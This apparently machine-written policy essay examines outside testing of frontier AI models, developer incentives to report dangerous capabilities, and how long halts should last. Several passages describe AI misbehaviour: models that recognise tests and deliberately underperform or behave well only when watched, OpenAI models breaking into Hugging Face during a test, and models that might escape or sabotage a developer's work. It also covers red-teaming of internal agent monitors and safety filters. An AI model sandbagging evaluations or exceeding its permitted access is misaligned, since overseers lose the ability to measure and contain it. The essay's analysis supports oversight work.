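Third-party testing directly addresses a developer's failure to test, a problem that several other remedies can make worse. It also means that ambiguous results are reviewed by a second person, who has less to lose from a bad result. But someone still has to choose the outside testers, pay them, give them access and decide what they may publish.

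### Three kinds of check

A legal duty to test leaves the testing to the developer. An outside auditor checks the developer's tests, much as an accountant checks a company's books, while an outside tester runs its own tests on the model. These three arrangements require very different access.

| | Developer's duty to test | Outside auditor | Outside tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | The developer | The developer | The tester |
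| Access to models | None for the authority | Enough to repeat some tests | Versions without safeguards, with tools, and the ability to train them further |
| Internal models | A list with the date each came into use | The same list, with all test results | The models themselves |
| Records | Proof that the tests took place | Full transcripts, criteria written before the tests, computing records | Technical instructions for running the model well |
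| Staff | A manager who signs the results | Interviews with the people who ran and read the tests | Engineers who can answer questions |
| Main weakness | The developer can run a feeble test | The auditor has little to check if the developer ran no tests | The tester may miss something the developer already knows |

An auditor, unlike a tester, can do a good deal without access to the model. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic supplied the unredacted report and a draft review by an internal team whose job was to challenge the report. Anthropic also answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. An internal critique is especially useful to an auditor because it may show where the company's experts disagreed.

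Outsiders can also test a company's defences by attacking them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how a member of METR's staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. British and American government testers got non-public versions of the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI use to block dangerous requests. The testers found ways round the filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them.

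### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Compulsory outside audits can produce almost no useful information. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, required yearly audits of factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure its pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Auditors could not work for the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Even so, factories paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, usually less than the measurements cost, so many auditors presumably skipped some measurements.

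Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment to change this. They took 473 factories and randomly chose about half for new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A common fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a small profit.
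- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges secretly repeated some of those auditors' readings too. The difference was clearest for particles in boiler smoke.

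| Readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Factories that hired their own auditors | Factories under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

Auditors hired by the factories reported that 93% of these readings were within the limit, but the colleges found that only 41% were. The auditors seem to have invented results just low enough to pass. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported higher pollution under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from choosing more honest firms.

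Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories, mainly because the dirtiest ones had put less into the water. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that factories cleaned up where an honest report was most likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. Accurate AI tests would likewise change little if the authority could not act on the results.

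The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one mattered. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that they helped. Two years may also be too short for auditors and colleges to start colluding. And the changes did little to get more factories to file audits. In any given year, between a quarter and just over a third filed none, under either set of rules.

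### Which of these features AI testing has

AI testing has almost none of the features that Duflo and colleagues introduced.

| Feature in Gujarat | AI testing in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Random choice of auditor | No; developers choose whom to let in |
| Payment from a common fund | No general fund; under a White House agreement, each company hires its own auditor |
| A second body repeats some of the tests | Not as a routine |
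| Higher pay for accuracy | No |

Repeat tests would probably be the easiest feature to copy. The developer would store the exact version of each model that outsiders tested, and a second organisation would retest a fifth of them. Unlike two pollution meters, which should give similar readings, two competent AI testers may get very different scores because one is better at eliciting a model's capabilities. The second tester would therefore have to repeat the original test to check that the first had reported honestly, and then run its own test to see whether the first had tried hard enough.

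Random assignment is harder with few qualified testers than it was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn how a client works, as they certainly would with a frontier developer. They also note that auditors in a small market have more reason to protect their reputations, but that, judging by recent American history, this is not enough to keep them reliable. The mutual auditor in Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme would make it harder for developers to look for a lenient auditor, as long as they could not replace it.

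### Access in late 2026

Most outsiders who test frontier models before release rely on the developer's permission. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side". Some testers said they now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks. Several testers may have to share one capped connection to the model, so none of them can run large tests in time. Chan thinks these problems arise because testers depend on the companies' goodwill.

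METR's work at Anthropic shows that a willing company will allow a lot of outside scrutiny but can still control much of it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

In October METR reviewed a different part of Anthropic's next risk report, on the danger that models might act against people's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but attributed this more to the models' limited capabilities than to the company's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring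 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This review was fairly light and relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part, but did neither.

Since 15 October, six METR staff have had nearly the same access to Anthropic's tools and systems as the company's own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). They work on Anthropic's hardware and have space in its offices. Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis, but it can redact confidential information, as it did in METR's November assessment. METR may state whether redactions affected its conclusions, so readers at least know when important evidence is missing.

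With this wider access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer has strong reasons to settle such a question in its own favour, but METR, an outsider, published its doubts. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) highlighted another finding, that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier although its chief executive wanted the industry to slow down.

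In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. When Anthropic's chief executive promised to embed evaluators, he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, although a bank can't remove its supervisors.

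Gyges wrote before the new access began, and METR's November findings suggest that friendly relations did not prevent criticism. But none of those findings forced Anthropic to stop work. Gyges's point about authority is the most serious, because a company would be most tempted to withdraw access when a finding threatened to halt its work.

### What the White House auditors will examine

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed an agreement with President Trump to check their own safety controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. An internal team will check that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator will also assess them. An independent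 committee of the board will receive reports from all three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems.

In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Each company is to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. The companies are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold the first board review by the same date. An auditor may therefore start work a month before the company has settled the standards to audit against. The companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

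These auditors will assess whether a company's controls work, but they need not run their own tests for dangerous capabilities. A good auditor might notice that a company had done no serious biology tests. But the company writes the standards and hires the auditor, who reports to the company's board, so a finding might never reach a public authority. The agreement is also voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms partly as "police yourselves".

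### Levels of assurance

A company could use the term "outside audit" for anything from a two-day check to a year of full access. Besides the safe harbour for auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

At level 1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. This was the best current practice in January 2026, when the paper was written, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI. Level 2 is the paper's near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Auditors would see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the whole company, including models it uses only internally. At levels 3 and 4 they would take progressively less on trust, and at level 4 they could rule out any serious deception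 by the company. Neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet.

An auditor who relies on the company's word can catch careless testing and doubtful interpretations, but may well miss a finding that managers have agreed to hide. This limits how much such an audit can help enforce a law against concealment. Level 2 would help by letting auditors interview staff and examine computing records that could reveal missing tests.

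Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial ties, work on standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing a company and working for it. A non-profit body would set standards for auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. They call for urgent work on how to pay auditors so that they depend less on the companies, but have not chosen a method.

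### What outsiders may still miss

Testers can examine only the models they know about. A developer could give them a weaker version or fail to mention a stronger one. A digital fingerprint of each model's weights would let the authority check later that testers had the right version, and records of computing use would make it hard to hide a large training run.

Tests are also falling behind the models. Many models now score so highly on routine hacking tests that the scores no longer distinguish between them. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder test using serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp would have to buy them for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Fifty flaws would cost up to $5 million. That is a lot for a small tester but little compared with a restriction that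 costs a developer $2 billion, so a modest fee on developers could pay for such tests.

A more fundamental problem is that a model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly, or behave well only because it thinks it is being watched. If a test would otherwise detect a dangerous ability 90% of the time, but the model recognises half of all tests and fails those on purpose, the chance of detection falls to 45%. Repeating the same test may not help. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

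A model may hide what it can do when it suspects a test. This affects the developer's tests too, but an outsider with a few days' access has fewer ways to get around it. The developer can study the model's internal workings and watch it do ordinary work for months. Outsiders working inside the company could read records of that work, where the model has less reason to suspect a test, and could bring tests that the developer had never used in training. Even with these methods, a model might not reveal everything it can do.

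Few people have the skills for this work. Anthropic has taken in six evaluators from METR. If all six companies in the White House agreement did the same, they would need 36, with expertise ranging from biology to computer security. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or hire specialists for part of the work. They also recommend waiting periods, which would make auditors more independent but harder to recruit, since many of the best candidates already work for developers.

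Every outside tester is another person who might leak a model's weights or a description of a dangerous ability, and the tests themselves can cause harm. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test inside a large company with its own security staff, and a small testing organization may find it harder to contain such models. Testers can reduce these risks by working on the developer's premises with its equipment, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, but this makes them more dependent on the developer.

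### Models that never reach the public

A rule that requires outside tests before release doesn't cover a model that a developer keeps for itself. On 15 July 2026, the date that Anthropic's August risk report covered, only the company's own staff could use its most capable model overall. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier to harm.

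Outsiders have begun to assess internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies took part voluntarily.

To decide when to test, an authority has to know that an internal model exists and what it is doing. Charnock and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both mention internal use but don't specify what developers should disclose about it. They suggest that developers report how long internal models work without human direction, how many of the models' changes to the training process an expert reviews, and what share of the company's internal computing the models use. Developers would also report benchmark scores after each major update to an internal model, or every 90 days if that came sooner.

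Outside tests could follow a similar schedule, with a full test before staff first use a model widely and shorter ones at fixed points during training. Testing only once a quarter would leave the same three-month gap as SB 53's quarterly summaries. Tests during training would interrupt work more often and give outsiders more access, but they might reveal a danger before the developer had spent as much on the model or promised it to customers.

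### Where the incentive goes

Good outside tests can make a developer willing to test its own models and report what it finds. The developer in the earlier example has a model with a one in five chance of being over the threshold, and a restriction would cost it $2 billion. Suppose the fine for concealing a finding is $250 million, there is no fine for not testing, and outsiders will test the model whatever the developer does.

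| Chance that outsiders catch a dangerous model | Cost of not testing | Cost of testing and reporting | Cost of testing and hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $360m | $400m | $405m |
| 30% | $120m | $400m | $135m |

If outsiders would catch a dangerous model 90% of the time, testing and reporting costs the developer $40 million more than not testing, so a developer that values the information at $100 million, as in the earlier example, will test and report. If outsiders would catch the model only 30% of the time, the same developer would still test but hide the result.

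Weakening the outside test from 90% to 30% would therefore save this developer $265 million on average, before counting the value of the information. The developer could weaken the test by picking a lenient tester, offering three days instead of three weeks, or withholding the version without safeguards. Outside testing makes it much harder for a developer to avoid looking for dangerous capabilities, but the developer still has a large incentive to influence who does the testing and how thorough it is.

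The changes tried in Gujarat mainly address how testers are chosen. An authority could assign the testers, pay them from fees on all developers, and have a second body repeat some of their work. To protect testers' access, the law would need to specify the minimum time, computing power and model versions they receive. If a developer provided less, the law could restrict its model as untested. Testers would also need to report directly to the authority, because a developer that can veto a report can suppress a finding.

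The wording of the results is harder to regulate. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but also thought they might have crossed a warning threshold. A company could truthfully quote only the first conclusion, and a tester with very little access could truthfully report that it had found no evidence of danger. The authority could require testers to say separately whether the model might be over the threshold, how likely their tests were to detect this, and what access the developer had refused. It would have to accept "We could not tell" as an answer and decide in advance what restriction, if any, should follow.

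## How severe the triggered restriction should be

Outside testers may establish what a model can do, but an authority still has to decide how severely to restrict its developer. A longer halt contains the danger better, but it also gives the developer more reason to avoid, dispute or hide the finding. The authority therefore has to weigh how much danger a restriction removes per report against how many developers it discourages from reporting.

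### How long a halt a penalty can support

If reporting brings the developer no reward, the inequality derived earlier becomes

F ≥ C × (1 − d) / d

where F is the penalty for concealment, C is the cost of the restriction and d is the chance that a hidden finding comes out. Turned round, it gives the costliest restriction that a given penalty can support, which is F × d / (1 − d). The table applies this to California's $1 million fine and to the $600 million that the EU could fine a developer with $20 billion in revenue. As before, a halt costs the developer $200 million a month.

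| Chance that a hidden finding comes out | Penalty needed | Costliest restriction, $1m fine | Costliest restriction, $600m fine | Longest halt, $600m fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 × C | $111,000 | $67m | 10 days |
| 50% | C | $1m | $600m | 3 months |
| 90% | C / 9 | $9m | $5.4bn | 27 months |

An authority that rarely catches concealment can't sustain long halts, even when the danger seems to call for them. It would do better to start with short halts and lengthen them as its inspectors, outside testers and whistleblower channels improve.

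Developers will also disagree about d, so the number of reports will fall gradually as the halt gets longer. Suppose the fine is $600 million and the beliefs about d among developers with dangerous models are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Suppose also that the safeguards a developer adds during a halt halve the remaining danger each month, and that hidden findings come out too late to prevent any harm.

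| Length of halt | Developers who report | Danger removed from each reported model | Danger removed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 75% | 50% | 38% |
| 2 months | 60% | 75% | 45% |
| 3 months | 50% | 88% | 44% |
| 6 months | 33% | 98% | 33% |
| 10 months | 23% | 99.9% | 23% |

The ten-month halt makes each reported model almost safe, but the two-month halt removes about twice as much danger in total. If the fine were $2 billion, the best halt would last about three months. These results depend on safeguards taking effect early in the halt. If reducing a danger took at least eight months of work, a two-month halt would achieve little, however many developers reported.

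### Outbreaks, woodpeckers and broken filters

Governments face a similar choice when they discover a disease outbreak. A report may bring medical help, but other countries may ban trade and travel in response. *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011) models a government that has private but imperfect evidence of an outbreak. In the model, some sanctions encourage reporting. If trading partners also penalise countries that report nothing, because they suspect a hidden outbreak, a government gains less by staying silent. Better detection technology may not increase reporting, since partners may react more harshly to a more reliable report.

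Both results carry over to AI. Restricting untested models would work like the sanctions on countries that don't report. Better evaluations could make developers less willing to report if the authority responded to more convincing results with longer halts.

A country that reports a danger can face restrictions within days, as South Africa did in 2021. After it reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus to the World Health Organization on 24 November, Britain, the United States and many other countries restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that they were punishing it for its skill in genetic sequencing. Dutch scientists later found Omicron in samples from 19 November, so the variant had reached Europe before the restrictions began. Britain lifted its restrictions after about three weeks and the United States after about five.

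South Africa reported the Omicron variant anyway, but it would have gained very little by staying silent. Laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong had also sequenced the variant, so it would almost certainly have been discovered without South Africa's report (d was close to one). The only developer with a dangerous model has much more to gain by waiting.

The red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird, nests in old pines, and US law limits logging where it lives. This led some landowners in North Carolina to cut their pines before the trees were old enough for the birds to nest in, when there was still nothing to report. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, studied more than 1,000 forest plots from 1984 to 1990. The closer a plot was to known woodpeckers, the more likely its owner was to cut the trees, and the younger the trees were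 when cut.

A developer that expects a bad finding might likewise release a model early, before the test that would trigger a restriction. Skipping the test altogether would in one respect be worse than cutting down the pines, because the untested model would keep its dangerous capability, while the landowners at least removed what the law restricted.

US officials later offered landowners Safe Harbor agreements, which began in North Carolina in 1995. Under these agreements, an owner who improves the habitat faces no new restrictions if more woodpeckers arrive. An AI authority could make a narrower promise, for example that if a developer reports a finding from a test the law did not require, the initial hold would last no more than 30 days. Developers would then have less to fear from running extra tests.

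Lower penalties can even improve compliance. *Truth or Consequences* (Livernois and McKenna, 1999) examines pollution rules under which factories report their own violations and the regulator can order those that admit one to fix it. Suppose 100 factories have broken filters, and a repair costs $100,000. The regulator inspects one factory in five, and any factory caught lying must pay $1 million and make the repair, so hiding costs $220,000 on average. If the fine for an admitted violation is $200,000, confessing costs $300,000, so every factory hides and the regulator finds only 20 of the broken filters. If the fine is $100,000, confessing costs $200,000, so every factory confesses. The lower fine might make factories careless, so that 130 filters break instead of 100, but the factories would repair all of them.

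This result applies only partly to AI. A lower fine helps the regulator because the factory still makes the repair. When a developer reports a dangerous capability, the restriction itself reduces the danger, so weakening it leaves some of the danger in place. The authority can safely remove only the parts of a restriction that cost the developer money without making anyone safer, such as a halt that continues while officials are too busy to review the new safeguards.

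### What replaced Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has tried both a severe consequence and a light one. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay new models whenever it lacked the safeguards their capabilities required. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

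Many people took this literally. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied Anthropic to the mast. Even so, the company could ease its requirements by rewriting them. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude model theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the dangers at that level did not depend much on such thefts.

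Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most at the threshold for automating AI research. There, the policy recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not misuse or steal its models. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse records of its AI development, test how its models behave and publish reports that an outsider has reviewed. Finding a dangerous capability now commits the company to work and publication, but usually not to a halt.

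Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it clearly leads in building a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can show that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until it can do the same. In both situations, Anthropic would lose little of its competitive position by delaying. The policy promises no delay in the most common case, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them cannot show that it has contained the risk. The first promise also depends on "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, and a company reluctant to stop could easily say it lacked that evidence.

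Anthropic's main new duty is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must state whether Anthropic believes it has crossed a threshold and why the benefits of its models justify the risks. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors create much of the danger anyway. A second new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists nonbinding safety goals, and Anthropic publicly grades its progress toward them.

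By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where it has not promised to. Anthropic must now disclose that it has made redactions, and the trust can demand an outside review. But only about 200 employees are sure to see an unredacted report, whereas in February all regular-clearance staff were to see it.

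The threshold for automating research has also changed again. Under the July version, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI progress were steady overall, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. The company argues that steady progress gives less reason to expect a runaway acceleration, and admits that the threshold has been hard to define. Outsiders would have had good reason to be suspicious of such a change under the old policy, but they have less reason now because crossing the threshold would have much milder consequences for Anthropic.

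### Whether lighter consequences produce more honest reports

Karnofsky argued for the change partly because people find it easier to be candid when a bad conclusion doesn't threaten a halt. Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet the hardest requirements alone, and cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found the highest level of security was "currently not possible". It could have made compliance easy by defining the higher safeguards loosely, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

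Critics reply that the threat of a halt was useful. Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly signaled danger and might have moved governments or other companies to act. If a company instead reported that the risk was unacceptable but justified releasing the model anyway, the report would not have the same effect. Mowshowitz worries that a company that never has to stop will invest too little in precautions. He cites Chris Painter of METR, who fears that without clear tripwires the danger could grow slowly and never set off an alarm.

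Few people on either side defend the old promise as it stood. Mowshowitz and Habryka both think Anthropic was right to abandon a policy it was not going to follow, though they want it held accountable for breaking its word. By April, a prediction market put the probability that Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause near zero. The threat of a pause can distort a company's findings even if nobody believes it, because publicly breaking the promise would also hurt the company.

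The objection that a report may change nothing is harder to answer. A report with light consequences for its author is still valuable if somebody else can act on it. South Africa's warning gave other countries time to prepare, whatever the consequences for South Africa. But Anthropic removed the consequence it controlled before anyone else had created one, and no US authority can yet stop a model because of what a Risk Report contains.

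The reports published since February offer some evidence for both sides. In its August report, Anthropic grades the steps of its argument rather than just declaring that its models pass. It admits that if a model had a severe, pervasive and undetected tendency to act against people's intentions, the company's defences would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also lists ways in which the assessment might be wrong. A company that had to prove its models safe or stop work might have been reluctant to write this.

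However, METR judged that the February report did not support its conclusion that one risk was very low, and that the August report fell far short of ruling out misalignment. Anthropic sounded more confident than an outsider thought it should, even with lighter consequences. Both reports also reached conclusions that were acceptable to the company, so its willingness to report a high risk is still untested.

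The evidence so far gives less support to the worry about investment. In April, Anthropic announced that it had met two goals on its Roadmap, including launching the security research projects. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met another goal in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. But the company had chosen goals it thought it could reach, and it judged for itself whether it had reached them.

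On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause that the policy did not require. The company held back its latest model and limited employees' use of it while it improved its safeguards, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Amodei said the delay could continue if the company was not satisfied by January. Johnson reports a six-week release delay, while Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a delay of at least six weeks in the first stage of training the next model.

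Mowshowitz promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. Six weeks is probably too short to settle whether he was. Amodei called such delays costly, but Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. The episode shows that a company can pause without a binding promise, at least when the pause is brief and the company can choose the terms.

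### Making a restriction cheaper to report

An authority could copy the useful features of this pause but set the terms itself, for example by tightening the restriction in steps as the evidence grows stronger.

| Evidence | Restriction | When it ends | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cheap test gives a warning sign | No wider use inside the company | After 14 days of further tests | $20m |
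| The developer cannot rule out the danger | No release, and limited internal use | After 45 days, unless outsiders confirm the danger | $150m |
| Outsiders confirm the danger | No release, and no further training of the model | When outsiders confirm that the safeguards work | $200m a month |

Suppose a warning sign has a 40% chance of leading to the second step, the second has a 25% chance of leading to the third, and the third lasts four months on average. Reporting a warning sign then costs the developer $160 million on average. With a $600 million fine for concealment, reporting pays if d is at least 21%. If every report led straight to the $2 billion halt, d would have to be at least 77%.

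The steps do much less to encourage reporting by a developer that already knows its model is dangerous. It expects to go through all three, at a cost of $970 million, and will report only if d is at least 62%. Graduated restrictions therefore work best for encouraging developers to report early, uncertain results. They also reduce the incentive to interpret results generously, because a developer that disputes a borderline result avoids only one step instead of the whole halt.

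A developer will see a short hold as cheap only if it believes the hold will stay short. If a one-month hold costs $200 million but has a one in four chance of stretching to ten months, its expected cost is $650 million. If the chance is one in 20, the expected cost is $290 million. A fixed review date helps to convince developers that the hold will be short, especially if it lapses unless officials give written reasons for extending it. But a developer could then wait out the month without telling officials anything, so time should count toward the hold only while outside testers have the access they need.

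The authority could avoid much of the problem by making every new model wait, whether or not anyone had found a danger, though this would delay harmless models too. Parekh reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If all models also had to wait 60 days before release, a developer that reported a danger on the first day would face no extra delay from a 60-day hold, and could use the time to add safeguards.

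Restricting release but not research would also reduce the developer's losses, because it could keep improving the model while earning nothing from it. This suits a capability that is dangerous mainly when the public can use it, such as giving novices advice about pathogens, but not a model that might escape or sabotage the company's own work, since that model could do harm before release. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released, and Anthropic limited its employees' use of its new model as well as withholding it from customers.

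A restriction that ends when the developer demonstrates adequate safeguards gives the developer a reason to build them. If spending $100 million on safeguards shortened a ten-month halt to four months, the developer would save $1.1 billion overall. Amodei similarly argues for pausing training rather than limiting the computing power that companies may use for research, because he thinks pauses reward companies for building safer technology.

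The required safeguards have to be possible. If a rule demanded security that nobody knows how to build, the halt would have no end, and few developers would report a capability that triggered it. If a capability is dangerous enough to need such security, an authority may have to impose the halt anyway and rely on inspectors and whistleblowers to find out about the capability. The authority should also have outsiders test the safeguards, since a developer losing $200 million a month has a strong incentive to exaggerate how well they work.

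Compensating a developer that reports would leave the restriction at full strength. With a $600 million fine, a $2 billion halt and a one-half chance of detection (d), the developer would need $700 million to make reporting worthwhile. The six companies in the White House agreement could spare taxpayers this expense by setting up an insurance pool, with the five that did not report paying $140 million each. The payment should cover only part of the developer's loss, so that no company profits from a dangerous model.

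The compensation paid to a restricted developer should also shrink with any delay in reporting. When bird flu strikes a British farm, the government pays for the healthy birds it culls but not for those already sick or dead, so a farmer who waits receives less. A developer could similarly lose a tenth of its compensation for each week between finding the capability and reporting it.

### Restricting the reporter or every similar model

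Suppose $1.2 billion of the $2 billion cost of a halt comes from losing position to competitors. If the authority restricted all similar models at once, the reporter would lose only the other $800 million. If d is 10%, the penalty needed to make it report would fall from $18 billion to $7.2 billion.

Anthropic argues for conditional promises for the same reason, since a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants legislation to control the pace of the whole frontier.

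However, restricting every developer changes what competitors want. If the authority restricts only the developer that reports, its rivals gain, so they have reason to test its public models, listen to staff they hire from it, and tell officials what they learn. If a report would halt the rivals too, they lose money whenever anyone's finding comes out, so they would prefer that every developer stay silent. A safety body run by the industry might come to prefer that as well.

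This could cancel the benefit of restricting everyone. Suppose d is 30% when rivals are willing to inform on one another and 10% when they are not. Restricting only the reporter then requires a penalty of about $4.7 billion, while restricting everyone requires $7.2 billion. The wider restriction needs the smaller penalty only if d stays above about 15%, so it works best when the authority has sources that don't depend on competitors, such as its own testers.

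The authority could also restrict only the reporter at first, perhaps to guard against false reports, and a month later extend the halt to similar models that its tests had shown to be dangerous. If losing its competitive position costs the reporter $120 million a month, it would lose $120 million before the halt reached rivals with dangerous models, instead of the $1.2 billion it would lose if it alone stayed restricted. A report would not restrict rivals with safe models, so only rivals that suspected their own models were dangerous would want the reporter to stay silent.

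A national authority can restrict only developers within its reach, so during a halt the reporter would still lose ground to Chinese companies that are only months behind. A six-week halt would probably be defensible despite this, but a ten-month halt would need other governments to impose it too.
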